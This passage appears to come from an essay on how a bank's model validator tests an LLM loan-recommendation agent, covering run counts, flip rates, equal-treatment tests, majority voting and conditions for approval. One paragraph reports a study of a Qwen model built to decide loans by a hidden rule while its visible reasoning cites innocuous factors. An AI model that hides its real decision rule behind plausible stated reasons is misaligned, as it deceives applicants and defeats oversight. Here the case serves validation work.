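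Mandl and colleagues sort automated steps by how easily someone can check the result and whether anyone can reverse its effect. Loan decisions are hard to check because a default may take years to appear, and hard to reverse because the bank cannot easily recover money it has paid out. They recommend that such steps either require human approval or use no language model at run time. The validator puts the agent in the bank's highest tier and keeps the underwriter.

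### Conceptual soundness

The validator first asks which parts of the job need a language model. The agent needs one to read payslips in hundreds of different layouts, but ordinary code can divide debt payments by income and compare the result with the bank's 40% limit. The developers left all three tasks to the model, so the validator asks them to move the calculation and the limit check into code.

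The agent also has only two possible answers. Mandl and colleagues warn that forcing a result encourages guessing, and recommend letting the agent stop and ask for review. *Janus* (2026) includes a simple version of this in its prompts for a consumer-loan system. The agent that reads applications must return an empty value if an application does not clearly state the amount. The validator asks for a third answer, "refer", and meanwhile tests the agent as submitted.

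### How many cases, and how many runs of each?

Two underwriters decide each test file separately, and a third settles any disagreement. The agent's accuracy is the share of its recommendations that match this reference decision. The validator freezes the tools' data and the date, turns off response caches, and runs each of $N$ files $k$ times. The variance of the measured accuracy is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a) = \frac{B}{N} + \frac{W}{Nk}.$$

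$B$ is the variance between cases, which arises because some files are harder for the agent than others. $W$ is the average variance between runs of the same file. Miller (2024) derives this decomposition for language model tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The standard error is the square root of the estimate's variance, and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

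Suppose a pilot gives $B = 0.09$ and $W = 0.04$. These values would arise if the agent split 80/20 between its two answers on a quarter of the files and never changed its answer on the rest. The run-to-run variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in the unstable quarter and zero elsewhere, so it averages 0.04 over all files. With two possible answers, two runs of a randomly chosen file disagree with probability $2W$, or 8%. Overall accuracy is about 85%.

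| Files × runs | Model runs | Standard error of accuracy | 95% margin on the 8% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 × 1 | 800 | 1.3 points | Cannot be measured |
| 400 × 2 | 800 | 1.7 points | ±2.7 points |
| 400 × 5 | 2,000 | 1.6 points | ±1.8 points |
| 400 × 100 | 40,000 | 1.5 points | ±1.4 points |
| 2,000 × 1 | 2,000 | 0.8 points | Cannot be measured |

Running 800 files once measures accuracy better than running 400 files five times, and it takes fewer than half as many model runs. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, likewise treats the number of questions as the most important influence on precision. With 400 files, the error cannot fall below 1.5 points, however many times each file is run. But running each file only once cannot show whether decisions flip, even with more files.

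Model runs may also be the cheapest part of the test. If the underwriters' time costs $50 per file and a model run costs $0.50, the 400 × 5 plan costs $21,000 and the 800 × 1 plan $40,400. For $21,000 the validator could label about 416 files and run each once, with a standard error of 1.8 points. That is worse than the 400 × 5 plan, so on a fixed budget some repetition improves the accuracy estimate too. The best number of runs per file is

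$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B} \cdot \frac{\text{cost per file}}{\text{cost per run}}} = \sqrt{0.444 \times 100} \approx 7.$$

The validator chooses 400 files and five runs.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make results less variable, unless the bank will use the agent at that temperature. Suppose greedy decoding always returned the agent's usual answer, and this answer was right for half of the unstable files. $W$ would fall to zero, but $B$ would rise from 0.09 to 0.13. The standard error for 400 files would be 1.8 points, and repeating the runs would not reduce it.

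The formula also requires the files to be independent. A validator who is short of files might make ten variants of each of 40 real ones, and those variants would not be independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with maths problems. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The usual correction multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of variants per source and $\rho$ is the correlation between variants. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large, so the 400 files give the same precision as about 108 independent ones.

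Files that share only a branch or a loan officer are probably much less alike. In Qiu's software tests, the source of a task explained only about 3% of the variance for a typical system. The validator can estimate the correlation from a pilot or from tests of earlier agents.

### What zero flips would show

The developers have already run 60 applications twice each and seen no flips. If the true flip rate were 5%, the probability of seeing no flips in 60 independent trials would be $0.95^{60}$, or 4.6%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result is therefore compatible with a flip rate of up to 4.9%. At that rate, about 4,900 of the bank's 100,000 applicants a year would get a different recommendation on a second run.

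Each trial has to use a different, randomly chosen application. If the developers had used 12 applications and run five pairs of each, they might have had as few as 12 independent trials, which would have put the upper limit at 22%.

The validator also learns little about any one applicant from five runs. An agent that splits 80/20 on a file gives five identical answers about a third of the time, so the validator's plan would miss about that share of such files. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends about 100 runs for a stable estimate of a model's success rate on a single question. With 100 runs, the 95% margin of error on an 80% rate is still about 8 percentage points. The validator does 100 runs only on the few files that underwriters found hardest to decide.

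### Outcomes

Before the test, the validator set two limits. The 95% interval for accuracy had to stay above 80%, and the measured flip rate had to be at most 10%.

| | Salaried | Self-employed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 68% | 85% |
| 95% interval | 87% to 93% | 61% to 75% | 82% to 88% |
| Two runs disagree | 4% | 19% | 8% |

The agent passes overall but fails badly on self-employed applicants, with an accuracy of 68%. The first two underwriters disagreed with each other on 40 of the 400 files, so nobody should expect 100% accuracy, but 68% is still too low.

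The underwriters' decisions are also only expert opinion. Where a model relies heavily on expert judgement, the April guidance suggests using outcomes to evaluate that judgement. The validator therefore runs the agent on 1,000 old loans to salaried borrowers, 50 of whom defaulted, using each file as it stood on the day of the application. The agent would have refused 130 borrowers, including 30 of those who defaulted. The default rate among the rest would have been 2.3% instead of 5%, but the bank would also have lost 100 customers who did not default. This result is encouraging, although the test covers only borrowers the bank approved.

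A further 300 files each contain a clear reason for refusal, such as a forged payslip. The agent approves none of them, which puts the upper limit on its rate of such errors at about 1%. If 5,000 applications a year contained a clear reason for refusal, the agent could still recommend approving about 50 of them.

### Equal treatment

The validator also needs to know whether the agent treats applicants with the same finances alike. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) provides a template for this test. In its prompt, someone who earns $50,000 and has a credit score of 680 applies for a $10,000 loan, and the model must give a rating from 0 to 100. The finances stay fixed while the applicant's gender, race, age, citizenship and education change. This isolates the effect of the labels, but real loan files rarely state a person's race. The validator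 instead changes the name, the address and the quality of the English, which altered a loan decision in *Biases in the Blind Spot*.

Comparing two versions of the same file is far more precise than comparing two groups of people. If the name has no effect, the variance of the difference in approval rates between the two versions is $2W/(Nk)$. With 400 files and five runs of each version, the standard error is 0.6 points, so a difference of more than about 1.2 points would be evidence of unequal treatment. With separate groups of 400 applicants and an approval rate of 60%, the standard error would be 3.2 points. In the paired test, doubling the runs per version reduces the variance as much as doubling the number of files, because the differences between files cancel out.

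An agent can pass this test and still treat similar people differently by chance. If it gives one recommendation 80% of the time and the opposite one 20% of the time for the same finances, two applicants with those finances will get opposite recommendations 32% of the time.

### Replay and reasons

In the main test, the recommendation changed at least once on 67 of the 400 files. The validator used the stored records to find the first important difference between the runs of each of these files. In 41 of them, the agent requested different numbers of months of bank statements. In the other 26, the agent had the same evidence but judged it differently.

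These two groups need different remedies. The developers can set the period to 12 months in the program and check the change with fresh runs, but the other 26 files have no such simple repair.

The validator then applies the changed-factor test to the agent's two most common reasons for refusal. Lowering the debts of applicants refused for "excessive obligations" cuts their refusal rate from 90% to 12%. Lengthening the employment of those refused for "length of employment" cuts theirs only from 88% to 85%. The bank can't use the second reason in its notices until the developers find out what causes these refusals.

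*Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) shows how misleading a model's stated reasons can be. It describes a version of the open model Qwen3.5-9B whose loan decisions follow a hidden rule about which companies had bought and sold the applicant's old loan. In one example, the rule called for approval, but the model's visible reasoning cited a debt ratio of 39%, a credit score of 679 and the modest size of the loan, none of which would seem odd to an underwriter. Changing the debt ratio might show that it was not the real reason, but would not reveal the rule.

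One remedy is to have the model only put an existing ranking of factors into words. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) compared this with having models work out the ranking themselves, and concluded that they are better suited to describing an existing one. This only helps if the bank has a trustworthy ranking to start from, as it would with a scorecard or a rule.

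### Three positions on variation

The validator now has to decide what to do about an agent that changes its recommendation on 8% of files.

One option is to require identical outputs. The bank would probably have to replace its hosted model with an open one, which might be less accurate. The agent would be easier to debug, but it would repeat its mistakes. Two people with the same finances could still get opposite answers because they worded their applications differently.

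Computer scientists use the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases in which several models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. The bank's choice among such models then decides the outcome for some applicants near the boundary, for reasons unrelated to them. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have argued that a single arbitrary decision is not usually a moral wrong, but they worry about one algorithm, or several similar ones, shutting the same person out of many opportunities.

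Identical outputs have a drawback if many lenders use the same agent. Suppose the agent refuses an applicant in 80% of runs. If ten lenders ran it independently, there would be an 89% chance that at least one run recommended approval. If they all ran it in the same fixed mode, all ten might refuse her. But random variation gives little protection to someone who applies to only one bank, and each application may leave an enquiry on her credit file.

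The second position accepts variation within tested limits. Mandl and colleagues defend a general version, in which a model may vary freely until a fixed check decides whether its result can take effect. They acknowledge that two different results may both pass the check. This is a serious gap in lending, because "approve" and "refuse" could both be properly formatted and supported by real evidence.

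The bank can narrow the gap by running the agent three times on each application and sending any disagreement to an underwriter for a full review, without a recommendation. On a file with an 80/20 split, this happens 48% of the time. The chance that two such applicants get opposite recommendations falls from 32% to 0.8%, although one may get a full review when the other does not. Of all applications, 12% would need a full review. These reviews, at $25 each, and the two extra model runs per application would together cost about $400,000 a year.

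In the third position, the model extracts facts and a fixed rule decides. Mandl and colleagues recommend moving conclusions into deterministic rules where possible, but they have not tested this advice, and their worked example is a software change. *Janus* comes close to applying this design to lending. One agent extracts the amount and purpose of a loan, and a second recommends a decision under a mandate that allows up to €5,000 for a "legitimate purpose". Code could apply the amount limit, but somebody would have to define a legitimate purpose. The second agent also receives the original application, so it can use more than the extracted facts.

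The model can still make errors under this design, but the bank can find them more easily. *Janus* stores amounts in cents, so a model that wrote 4000 instead of 400000 would turn a €4,000 loan into a €40 one, but code can detect this by comparing the figure with the application form. Small differences in extraction change the decision only near a limit. If the model classifies a bank transfer differently in 3% of runs, and this affects only the 10% of applicants closest to the debt limit, two runs will disagree on about 0.6% of applications.

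A rule can be wrong too, since it doesn't account for an applicant at 41% having large savings. Its cutoff is also arbitrary, because 40.1% is hardly riskier than 39.9%. But the rule is the same for everyone, the bank can state it, and an applicant can dispute the figures. The bank can also send everyone between 38% and 42% to an underwriter.

Writing the rules takes work. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank that extracts rules from internal lending policies and checks corporate loan files against them for exceptions and missing information. A bank could have its credit staff review the extracted rules once and then hard-code them. The April guidance excludes plain rule-based software as well as agents, so this design could fall outside it unless the rule is a statistical scorecard.

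| Position | Correctness | Cost | Equal treatment near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical outputs | No better; mistakes repeat | Probably rules out hosted models | Same file, same answer; a new name or wording can change it |
| Variation within tested limits | Measured; review can catch some errors | Repeated runs and 12% full reviews | Poor without referral, much better with it |
| Model extracts, rule decides | Depends on the facts and the rule | Writing and maintaining rules | Same facts, same answer; extraction errors matter near a limit |

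For lending, the third position is best where the bank can state its policy as a rule, and the second is reasonable for the remaining judgements. Identical outputs are useful for testing but should not be a condition of approval.

### Why not take a majority vote?

The developers propose running the agent five times and using the majority answer. If a single run gives the usual answer with probability 0.8, the majority gives it with probability

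$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, 0.8^{j}\, 0.2^{5-j} = 0.942.$$

Agreement with the usual answer rises from 80% to 94%. Whether this helps the applicant depends on whether the usual answer is right.

| Usual answer | One run is correct | Majority of five is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 94% |
| Wrong | 20% | 6% |
| Right for half of such applicants | 50% | 50% |

On the bank's unstable files, the agent's most frequent answer is right about half the time, so taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes the agent more consistent but not more accurate. If that answer were right 70% of the time, voting would raise accuracy on these files from 62% to 68%. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that majority voting changes a model's average score as well as its variation, so the validator would have to test the voting system separately.

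Voting also helps least when the agent's runs are almost evenly split. If the agent approves an applicant in 51% of runs, a majority vote over five runs approves her about 52% of the time. The underwriter also can't tell a three-to-two vote from a unanimous one unless the bank shows the count. The validator rejects the proposal and prefers to refer cases where the runs disagree.

### Monitoring and approval with conditions

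The validator wants a weekly run of frozen cases with an alarm, and also wants to measure flips on real applications. The bank will run the agent a second time on a random 1% of live files, using the same saved credit report so that the applicant does not get another enquiry. With 75,000 salaried applicants a year, this gives 750 pairs, with about 32 flips expected. The bank will also track how often underwriters reject a recommendation and how many new borrowers miss one of their first three payments.

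The validator approves the agent for six months, under these conditions:

- It handles only salaried applicants and only makes recommendations.
- The program calculates the debt ratio, applies the 40% limit and always fetches 12 months of bank statements.
- The agent runs three times on each application, and the underwriter sees no recommendation if the runs disagree.
- No refusal notice cites length of employment until the agent passes a new test of that reason.
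- The validator repeats the main test after these changes and after any change of language model.

The first three months are a pilot with 5,000 applications, in which underwriters decide each case before they see the agent's recommendation. The agent may not go beyond the pilot until it passes the repeated test. At the flip rate measured for salaried applicants, about 6% of files would need a full review, or 4,800 in a full year.

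### A sample finding

The April guidance recommends documentation that helps a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions. The validator's finding on self-employed applicants might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The agent's recommendations for self-employed applicants are unstable and too often wrong |
| Severity | High; prevents use for this group |
| Test | 100 files, five runs each, with frozen tool data and no response cache |
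| Accuracy | 68% (95% interval 61% to 75%); the interval had to stay above 80% |
| Flip rate | Two runs disagreed 19% of the time (95% interval 14% to 24%); the limit was 10% |
| Likely cause | The recommendation changed on 40 files. In 29 of them, the agent had requested bank statements for different periods |
| Possible effect | Of 25,000 self-employed applicants a year, about 4,800 would get a different recommendation on a second run |
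| Restriction | Underwriters decide all applications from self-employed people without the agent |
| Required action | Fix the statement period in the program and add rules for averaging irregular income |
| Test for closure | 100 new files, five runs each, under the same limits; the developers may not see the files beforehand |
| Developers' response | They accept the restriction but dispute the reference decision on nine files. Even if all nine changed in the agent's favour, accuracy would be at most 77% |
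| Owner and date | Head of consumer lending, 31 March 2027 |
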